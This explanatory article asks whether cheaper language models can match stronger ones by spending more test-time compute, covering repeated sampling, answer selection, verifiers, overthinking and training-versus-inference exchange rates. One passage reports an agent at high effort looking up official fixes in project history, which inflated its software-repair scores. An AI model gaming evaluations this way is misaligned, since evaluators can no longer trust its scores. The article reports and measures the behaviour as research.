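# Test-time compute and capability tiers: can cheaper language models match stronger ones by computing longer?

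## Test-time compute, capability tiers and the question between them

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation that a trained language model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is the computation used to make the model. A developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for test-time compute on every task, and can pay more for longer reasoning, extra attempts or a longer run with tools such as a web browser. This makes models harder to rank. If a cheap model improves when it computes for longer, then with enough money it might match an expensive model run on a small budget. Whether a model belongs in a weaker or stronger group would then depend partly on how much its user spends on each task.

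### Tokens, reasoning models and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is around 750,000 words. The number of tokens is a fair measure of test-time compute for any one model but a poor one for comparing models, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. A large model usually costs more per token too.

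During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running it over enormous quantities of text. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

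*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as spending extra, controllable computation on a task while the trained model's parameters stay frozen. In its notation, an ordinary run has a baseline budget *c*₀, and scaling means choosing a larger budget *c*, which might stand for more sampled answers, more reasoning steps, a deeper search or more tool calls. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a comparison with employers, who can get better work from staff by giving them more years of training or more time for each job.

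Scaling test-time compute became a public topic on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against "train-time compute" and "test-time compute" in two side-by-side charts. Researchers had already sampled many answers from one model, but with o1 a leading developer presented thinking time as something to scale up alongside training.

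o1 was a reasoning model, meaning one that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before it answers. The steps consume tokens. OpenAI does not show them as answer text but bills them as output, so a one-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests. Many models now also have a setting for how much they reason. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks mix several kinds of thinking, labels these settings Low, Medium, High and X-High, and treats every combination of model and setting as a separate examinee. What receives a score, in other words, is a model at a budget, and one model can occupy several places in the same ranking.

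Longer tasks need an agent, because a model on its own answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness from the "scaffold", the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, but notes that makers of coding agents use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader definition is simpler. Under either definition, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent tests the model and the harness together. A poor harness can use up a budget without solving tasks that a better one would have solved within it.

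### Budgets and the multiply-by-ten scale

A budget is the limit on one attempt at a task. Testers set it in tokens, money, time or turns. A turn is one cycle in which the model produces output and the harness returns a result. These units are hard to convert into one another. OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per million tokens may not mean a lower bill, because models split the same text into tokens differently and generate different amounts of text.

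A success curve shows the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves at a range of budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this curve as the proper description of what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a single score can mislead because it is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. The score comes close to the most that the model and its harness can achieve only once the curve has plateaued.

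The horizontal axis of such a chart nearly always runs in steps that each multiply the budget by ten, partly because budgets vary so widely. AISI has used limits from 2.5 million tokens per task to more than 100 million. On a linear axis ten centimetres long and ending at 100 million, a budget of one million would sit a millimetre from the left edge, and a budget of 10,000 would be indistinguishable from zero. The multiplying scale gives every order of magnitude, or factor of ten, the same width.

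Ord objects that the scale also makes the results look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain costs ten times as much as the last, even though it looks like steady progress. If a model solves 20% of tasks on a $1 budget and 30% on a $10 budget, a straight line means that 40% costs $100 and 50% costs $1,000. OpenAI's o1 charts used this scale and left the amounts off the horizontal axis, so readers could not tell how much compute the improvement had taken.

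### Four things called a tier

"Tier" has at least four meanings in discussions of AI, and test-time compute affects each of them differently.

In everyday use, a tier is a product or price class. Developers sell families of models in several sizes, and the larger ones usually cost more to run. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, has a model named Inkling with 975 billion parameters, and in July 2026 it added a smaller one with 276 billion (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Both have adjustable thinking effort. The small model at full effort may therefore cost more on a given task than the large one at its lowest setting, so the price order is not fixed.

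In a developer's safety framework, a tier, or capability threshold, is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers have released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. To determine whether a model has reached a threshold, someone has to measure what it can do at some compute budget.

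Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The threshold counts only training compute, so no amount of inference compute can move a model across it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys rules of this type, lists the Act as not addressing inference.

Finally, benchmark designers use "tier" for the difficulty of tasks. FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has four numbered tiers, the last of which contains research-level problems. The same model may solve some top-tier problems with a large compute budget and none with a small one.

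The dispute is over an idea behind the other three uses, that some models differ in kind from the ones below them rather than being just a few points better. A group of models set apart in this way is a capability tier. A price list can work without this idea, but safety and legal thresholds are harder to justify without it, since they exist to treat models on one side of a line differently from those on the other.

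### Three claims about computing longer

The claim that test-time compute erodes capability tiers can mean three things. The most modest is overtaking at unequal budgets, where a weaker model with a large budget beats a stronger model with a small one. A more demanding version is parity at equal cost, where the weaker model does as well as the stronger one when the same amount of money is spent on each. The most ambitious is equal ceiling, where the weaker model can do everything the stronger one can, given a large enough budget.

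An invented example shows how much these differ. We run a cheap model and a strong one on the same set of tasks and record the share each solves at five levels of spending per task.

| Money spent per task | Cheap model solves | Strong model solves |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| $1 | 25% | 45% |
| $10 | 40% | 65% |
| $100 | 48% | 78% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 80% |

Overtaking is true here because the cheap model solves 48% of the tasks at $100, while the strong model solves 45% at $1. Parity at equal cost is false because the strong model is ahead in every row. Equal ceiling also looks false. The last tenfold increase in spending added only two points for each model, and the curves have flattened at about 50% for the cheap model and about 80% for the strong one.

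When a small model beats a large one by computing longer, that result alone shows very little. The weaker model's best result only has to exceed the stronger model's worst, which will happen with almost any two models whose results improve with compute if their budgets are far enough apart.

The gap between the models also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per million tokens and the strong one $10. At a million tokens each, the strong model scores 65% at a cost of $10 and the cheap one 25% at a cost of $1, a gap of 40 points. At a dollar each, the gap is 20 points. Only the comparison in dollars bears on parity at equal cost.

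Researchers also differ over how much computation the stronger model may use in these comparisons. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examines whether a low-cost model with extra computation can match a single answer from a stronger model without costing more. This is a practical question for a buyer who would otherwise pay for that single answer. But the test is easier for the low-cost model than one in which the stronger model may also reason longer or try again, and passing it doesn't show how the two would compare if both used more computation.

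A cheap model can have either an equal ceiling or parity with a strong model without having the other. Suppose the cheap model in the table keeps improving until it solves 80% at $100,000 per task, while the strong model stays at its plateau. Their ceilings are then equal, but the cheap model is still the worse purchase at every price shown. Suppose instead that the cheap model ties with the strong one at ten cents and at a dollar, then stalls at 50%. It would be just as good for small jobs but no use for the hardest ones.

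Ord's account of what counts as progress on these charts helps separate the two cases. If one system's curve has the same shape as another's but is shifted sideways, the system needs a fixed multiple of the money to do the same things, which is a difference in price. But if its curve levels off at a lower height, no amount of extra spending is enough, and this is much closer to what people mean when they call models different in kind.

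Plateaus are not fixed, though. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) distinguishes scaling that helps only up to the largest amount of compute per task the model used in training from scaling that keeps helping beyond it. Tillman expects the second kind to improve as developers get better at managing a model's working text over long runs and at coordinating several agents. A plateau measured with one harness may therefore be too low for the same model in a better one, and a claim that two plateaus are equal or unequal holds only for the set-ups tested.

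### Decisions that assume a ranking

Each of the three claims could undermine a different kind of decision. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it, compares the result with a capability threshold and chooses safeguards accordingly. Rising success with budget can make this process unreliable, even without parity or equal ceilings. If users later use much more compute per task than the testers did, a model that scored below the threshold may perform above it. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide safety-relevant trends for this reason, and proposes that developers' frameworks account for realistic high-compute use.

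Limits on access depend on the other two claims. A developer may keep its most capable model for vetted customers and sell a cheaper one to everybody. If the cheaper model can do the same dangerous work for the same money, the restriction achieves little. If it can do so only at a thousand times the cost, the restriction still stops most people but perhaps not a government. Training-compute thresholds have a similar problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord raised the possibility that a model trained with too little compute to fall under a law could, with enough inference, become as powerful as the models the law covers.

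Forecasters also need rankings, since they extrapolate from the scores of successive models. When the newer models had larger compute budgets, some of the trend comes from the extra compute rather than better models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators compare models at matched budgets over a wide shared range or, if they cannot, account explicitly for the difference.

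## How extra compute becomes a correct answer

A model can use the same token budget for one long chain of thought or for dozens of short answers, and the two approaches fail for different reasons. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the popular methods into long chains of thought, parallel sampling, multi-turn correction and tree search, in which a program extends several partial solutions and drops the weaker ones. Agents can also keep acting on their environment until the budget runs out.

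### Ways to spend a budget

Longer reasoning is the easiest method for the user, who only has to raise the effort setting. The model can use the extra steps to split a problem into parts, or to try an idea and abandon it. It gives one answer at the end, so nobody has to choose among several.

Making independent attempts means sending the same prompt many times. A model picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary, and one may be right when the others are wrong. The harness then needs a rule for choosing which answer to submit.

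In critique and revision, the harness gives the model its own answer and prompts it to identify what is wrong. If the model reports a fault, the harness prompts it for a corrected version, and the cycle can repeat.

Before each step of a long tool-using run, the model rereads everything that has happened so far, so cost rises faster than the number of turns. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on a set of software repairs. The average number of model calls per run rose from 14.7 to 28.4, while the cost of input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60. When the history nearly fills the context window, the most text the model can read at once, the harness can replace the older turns with a summary. The run can then continue almost indefinitely, but the agent loses any detail that the summary left out.

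*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* points out that an agent's actions can change its environment, so a harness can't always throw away a flawed run and start another.

### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

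1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a cheap model has *p* = 2% and costs $0.05 an attempt, 35 attempts cost $1.75 and have a 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 50.7%, chance of producing a right answer. A stronger model that succeeds half the time for $2 does slightly worse for slightly more money. At $4, the stronger model's two attempts reach 75%, while the cheap model's 80 attempts reach 80%. The cheap model would therefore at least match the stronger one at equal cost and have the same ceiling, with one twenty-fifth of its success rate per attempt.

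That result depends on every task having the same *p*. Suppose the cheap model has *p* = 0 on four tasks in ten. Coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, then cannot exceed 60%, however many attempts the model makes. A single-attempt score would not reveal this limit. If *p* is 3.3% on the other six in ten, the average is still 2%, but 35 attempts now cover 42% of the tasks instead of 51%.

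Whether *p* is ever exactly zero is partly a technicality. In principle, a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability will solve any problem eventually. But if *p* is one in a million, the model needs about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, which would cost $35,000 at five cents per attempt.

The best-known measurements of coverage come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. The much smaller Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

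The older Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. On mathematics problems, however, Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain probably comes from lucky guesses, since the test checks only the final answer and 10,000 attempts will hit many small whole numbers. Still, the contrast suggests that repeated attempts can help a model in one field even if they don't help it in another.

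Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar slopes on a logarithmic scale but different starting points. A smaller model needed a roughly constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. By Ord's test, this is a difference in how much compute the models need. The Pythia result on contest problems looks more like a difference in kind, at least within any budget that Brown and colleagues could try.

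### Choosing which answer to submit

Coverage counts a task as solved even if nobody knows which attempt solved it. Final success needs another factor:

final success = coverage × correct selection

Correct selection means submitting a right answer when at least one is present. If the cheap model's harness does this 60% of the time, the model's success rate falls from 50.7% to about 30%. The stronger model's rate stays at 50% because it made only one attempt, so no selection was needed.

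Even 60% would be hard to achieve in this example, because when 35 attempts at *p* = 2% include a right answer, they usually include only one or two. Picking an answer at random would succeed 2% of the time, the same as making a single attempt, so the money spent on the other 34 would be wasted.

Majority voting has a different weakness, which is that it submits the most common final answer even when that answer is wrong. Extra votes make success nearly certain if the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, and failure nearly certain if some wrong answer is more common. Once there are enough votes to establish the most common answer, further attempts don't change the result, even if a few of them are correct.

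Brown and colleagues found this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. To choose an answer, they tried voting, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. With the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

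Newer models can judge their own attempts, but they still often fail to pick a correct one when it is available. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* collected 500 sets of candidate programs, of which 457 contained a correct one. A model judge submitted a correct program in 376 cases. Running the same candidates on the few examples printed with each problem, and submitting the one that passed the most, succeeded in 453. Much of the gap arose because the judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the judge's total to 437, leaving 16 tasks where the examples did better for some other reason.

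Agent runs are harder to judge than short programs because success may depend on a detail much earlier in the run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 tasks on which an agent had both succeeded and failed over five runs. A model judge's scores were close together, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 on 14 of the tasks. When gaps are this small, even a little noise in the scores can lead the judge to pick the wrong run.

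### What a reliable check is worth

An automatic check can remove the selection problem. The harness tests each attempt as it arrives and stops at the first one that passes. If the check never errs, final success equals coverage, so the cheap model's success rate returns to 50.7%. Stopping early also reduces the average number of attempts from 35 to about 25, and the average cost falls to $1.27.

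A proof checker comes close to this ideal, since it accepts a formal proof only when every step follows from the rules. Security exercises often have a similar check called a flag, a secret string that an agent can read only after breaking into the target and is very unlikely to guess. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are less reliable because a faulty program passes if no test exercises the fault.

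Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset itself listed as correct. Brown and colleagues' 56% result also relied on the same tests to select successful attempts and to grade them, but a programmer with a new bug seldom has a finished set of tests for the repair.

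Wrongly rejecting a correct answer usually just means that more attempts are needed. Wrongly accepting a bad one does more damage, because it limits the success rate however many attempts the model makes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and wrong but able to pass the check with probability *f*. Then the first attempt to pass is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + *f*), which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With *p* = 2% and *f* = 3%, that probability is 40%, so the cheap model can never match the stronger model's 50%.

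In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from two sets of short programming exercises to accept or reject models' attempts, then graded the accepted programs with much more thorough tests. Weaker models got wrong programs past the original tests more often than stronger ones did. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

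Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by wrong submissions. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. Programs for easy tasks tend to pass the tests early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. These were small exercises with models that are now old, so the numbers will not carry over to current systems, but the inequality still applies. It means that better tests can raise a weak model's ceiling without changing the model.

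### Repairing answers and spoiling them

Revision avoids the need to choose among many attempts, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

If revision repairs *r* = 20% of wrong answers and spoils *d* = 5% of correct ones, a model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 12 points and loses 2, ending at 50%. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 4.5, ending at 87.5%. Revision helps only when the starting accuracy *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is 80% here. At the same *r* and *d*, weaker models benefit more because they have more mistakes to repair. But a stronger model may well repair a larger share of its mistakes and spoil fewer of its correct answers, so *r* and *d* need to be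 measured separately for each model.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* reviews earlier work and reports that models seldom improve their reasoning by criticising it without outside feedback, and sometimes abandon right answers. Error messages and the results of running code are more useful because they give the model new information.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

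An early shortcut for making a model reason longer was to add the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested this on five models and found little benefit. On most problems, the answers did not change. In one example, a model was asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. It answered wrongly, corrected itself after one "Wait" and returned to the wrong answer after the next.

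Wu also showed that a curve of accuracy rising with reasoning length can easily mislead. When a harness cuts off reasoning at a series of limits, accuracy rises with the limit even for models not specially trained in long reasoning, but the increase only reflects how much accuracy the shorter limits took away. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, was trained by trial and error to reason at greater length, and it surpassed its earlier best as its answers grew longer. When comparing models, only this second kind of increase counts as added ability.

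The best method also depends on the model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several methods on eight open-weight models, generating more than 30 billion tokens. They recommend majority voting for every type of model they tested when the compute budget is large. When the budget is small, some models do best if the harness starts several attempts and takes the first to finish, while others do better with a single ordinary attempt. Widening beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers as it writes, did not improve results and often made them worse.

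They also divided each model's answers into shorter and longer ones, and the problems into easy and hard. The results show that models differ in how they handle length.

| Model | Easy, shorter | Easy, longer | Hard, shorter | Hard, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

All three models were less accurate on easy problems when they wrote longer answers, but Qwen3-32B was twice as accurate on hard problems when it wrote more. These results cannot show that length causes mistakes, since a model may write more because it is having trouble solving the problem.

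To investigate the cause, researchers have stopped a model partway through a chain of thought and made it answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every step, mostly with questions about images. They distinguish wasteful overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer but doesn't change it, from harmful overthinking, where the extra reasoning leads it to a wrong answer. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average, but users couldn't do this because they would need the answer key to know when to stop.

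The figure may also overstate the benefit of early stopping, because a model that answers after every step has many chances to be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking on 24% of open-ended questions and only 11% of multiple-choice ones. This weakens the luck explanation but doesn't rule it out.

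Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the problem by drawing 16 answers at each stopping point. Across six open-weight models, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end of reasoning was 9.03 points below the peak. Taking the highest of many noisy measurements still overstates the peak, so the true loss is probably smaller. Most of the late steps left accuracy unchanged, so overthinking wastes tokens more often than it causes wrong answers.

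Longer reasoning greatly reduces accuracy on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) hid trivial counting questions among irrelevant mathematics. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, even when the researchers set the reasoning budget. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate at every length. Gema and colleagues designed the counting tasks to cause trouble, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does.

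There are several explanations for why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One is that every step risks an error, and the accumulated errors eventually outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses this explanation, but its own is that the model runs out of capacity to attend to earlier text. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, point instead to the training data. They analysed a very simple model that learns to fit straight-line relationships and corrects its previous estimate at each reasoning step. If the training data barely covered a skill the task needs, the corrections can overshoot, and extra steps increase the error. If language models behave the same way, longer reasoning will help a weak model least on the tasks furthest from its training.

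### Effort settings and long runs in practice

Evidence from agents has become more favourable to extra reasoning as models have improved. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in four models of its time, and the higher setting did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 cases. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents operating a computer, found that high effort helped five of ten models, made no difference to four and harmed one. The harmed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dropped from 13.5% to 3.0% because it repeated the same reasoning until it used up its 20 steps. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, going from the lowest to the highest effort added 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for Astra 6.2, two of the strongest current models.

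The highest effort setting is not always the best. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. This drop may be noise, because they ran each task only once per setting, and such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance in their repeated runs on another benchmark. A cheaper policy, which starts at the lowest effort and moves up only after an attempt fails a correctness check, did at least as well as always using the maximum. Part of its success must come from the extra attempts it allows, and it works only where such a check exists.

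More effort can also raise a model's score without helping it solve more problems itself. Sun and colleagues used software repair tasks in which the project history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A curve of success against effort on the original tasks would therefore have included some successes that came from looking up the fix rather than from reasoning.

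Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested longer runs and repeated runs on searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. Repeated runs raised coverage, but the agents could not reliably pick out the successful ones. Longer runs improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off or results got worse, and individual tasks flipped between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of restarting at each budget and to the accumulated history, which seems to interfere with the agent's reasoning. Their main method kept that history and told agents to continue whenever they tried to stop, which is closer to adding "Wait" than to giving more time to an agent that still has work to do.

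## How much test-time compute replaces training compute

A developer can get a better score by running an existing model for longer or by training a new one with more compute. The exchange rate is how many times more test-time compute a model needs to reach the same score with a tenth of the training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 70% using 1,000 tokens per question, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 15,000 tokens to match it. The exchange rate is then 15, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 15).

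Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* writes the trade as an equation:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*ᶜ)

If training compute is divided by *x*, test-time compute must rise by a factor of *x*ᶜ to keep the system's output the same. The exponent *c* is therefore the number of orders of magnitude of test-time compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. That uncertainty matters a great deal when the cut in training compute is large. Training with 1,000 times less compute requires 1,000 times more test-time compute if *c* is 1, but about 32,000 times more if *c* is 1.5.

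### Where the trade stops

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and test-time compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the combinations that give the same score form a curve shaped roughly like an L. The curve is vertical at the left and flattens out at the right. In between, it slopes downwards because more of one kind of compute makes up for less of the other. Higher scores have their own curves, further up and to the right.

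On the vertical part of the trade-off curve, the model has had so little training that its success rate levels off below the target score, however much test-time compute it uses. It may almost never produce a right answer, or its wrong answers may pass the harness's check. The flat part exists because even a very well-trained model has to use some compute on each task, if only to write one short answer. Between these two ends, according to Epoch AI, test-time compute can often be traded for training compute over a few orders of magnitude.

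An exchange rate therefore applies only over the range where more compute still improves performance. It can show how much extra compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, but a good rate doesn't mean that the two models have the same maximum performance.

### Early estimates, from board games onwards

The trade between training compute and test-time compute is easiest to see in games. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on search, evaluating more than 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while evaluating far fewer positions, because it had learned in training which moves were worth considering.

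*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much test-time compute replaces training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Test-time compute was the number of positions searched, from 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times the training compute could match another's playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position. For any one network, playing strength rose with search along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off.

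Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise. But Hex is an unusually favorable case. The rules determine the winner, perfect play is possible on a board this small, and the largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. So there was no strong reason to expect the same figure for language models.

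Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for Epoch AI written with Atkinson, looked at several techniques across games and language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the estimates in orders of magnitude, which come to roughly these factors:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in test-time compute |
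|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Repeated attempts with a cheap check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |
| Repeated attempts with an expensive check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Removing parameters from a model (pruning) | about 10 times more | about 10 times less |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times more | 5 times less |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses a nearly equivalent range, in which increasing inference compute tenfold is worth a roughly 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute.

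When answers are easy to check, the rate in this table is surprisingly poor, with a hundredfold increase in test-time compute replacing only a tenfold increase in training compute. But the trade continues for much longer. With a proof checker, for example, extra test-time compute can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute. When answers are hard to check, the rate is better, but the trade stops at tenfold.

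### Problems the smaller model can already sometimes solve

For language models, the rate at which test-time compute replaces training compute depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 high-school competition math problems. The larger model gave one answer to each problem. The smaller one could revise its answers or search among many, using a trained verifier to choose between them, until both models had used the same total compute.

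Training counts towards that total, so the small model's allowance depends on how much work it will do in its lifetime. Let the small model cost *X* to train and *Y* to run in the ordinary way. A model with *M* times as many parameters costs *M* times as much on both counts. If the small model may multiply its inference by *k*, then:

*X* + *kY* = *M*(*X* + *Y*), so *k* = *M* + (*M* − 1)*X*/*Y*

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. A model with 14 times as many parameters (*M* = 14) therefore needs 14 times as much compute to train and run on the same number of tokens. The smaller model can use the difference for extra inference. If the models would normally write 16% as many tokens in use as they read in training, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by about 258 before its total compute matches the larger one's. If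 they would write 22 times as many tokens as they read, it can multiply its inference compute by only about 16.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the three easiest groups, and sometimes the fourth, the small model with extra inference generally did better than the larger model when the expected workload was light. On the hardest problems, or with a heavy workload, the larger model was usually the better use of compute.

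The coverage formula explains most of this. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 258 independent attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one right answer. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is under 3%. A single attempt would probably fail on either problem, so it is a poor guide to how much extra compute would help.

The comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is. The larger model had only one attempt, and the small one had extra training in revising and verifying answers. The budget also left out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly needs to reason with it.

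*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, on the same 500 problems, a model with 1 billion parameters and a carefully tuned test-time method beat one with 405 billion parameters. The best method varied with the model, the reward model that scored its steps and the difficulty of the problem. The result comes from a single benchmark of school mathematics, on which small models already solve many of the problems, so it doesn't show how much test-time compute replaces training compute in general.

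### An estimate from public benchmark results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used existing results to estimate how much test-time compute replaces training compute. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, and most of the training-compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; a mathematics competition; a test of reasoning over long documents; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields.

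Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, and by the number of tokens used over the whole benchmark, then averaged the ten highest scores in each combination. Joining these averages gave one curve of score against tokens for each band of training compute. A horizontal line across the chart showed how many tokens models in each band needed to reach the same score.

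The curve for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 0.70 on GPQA Diamond at 111,300 tokens, while the curve for 10²⁴ FLOP reached it at 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the actual factor is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The corrected factor of 14 still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range and is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex.

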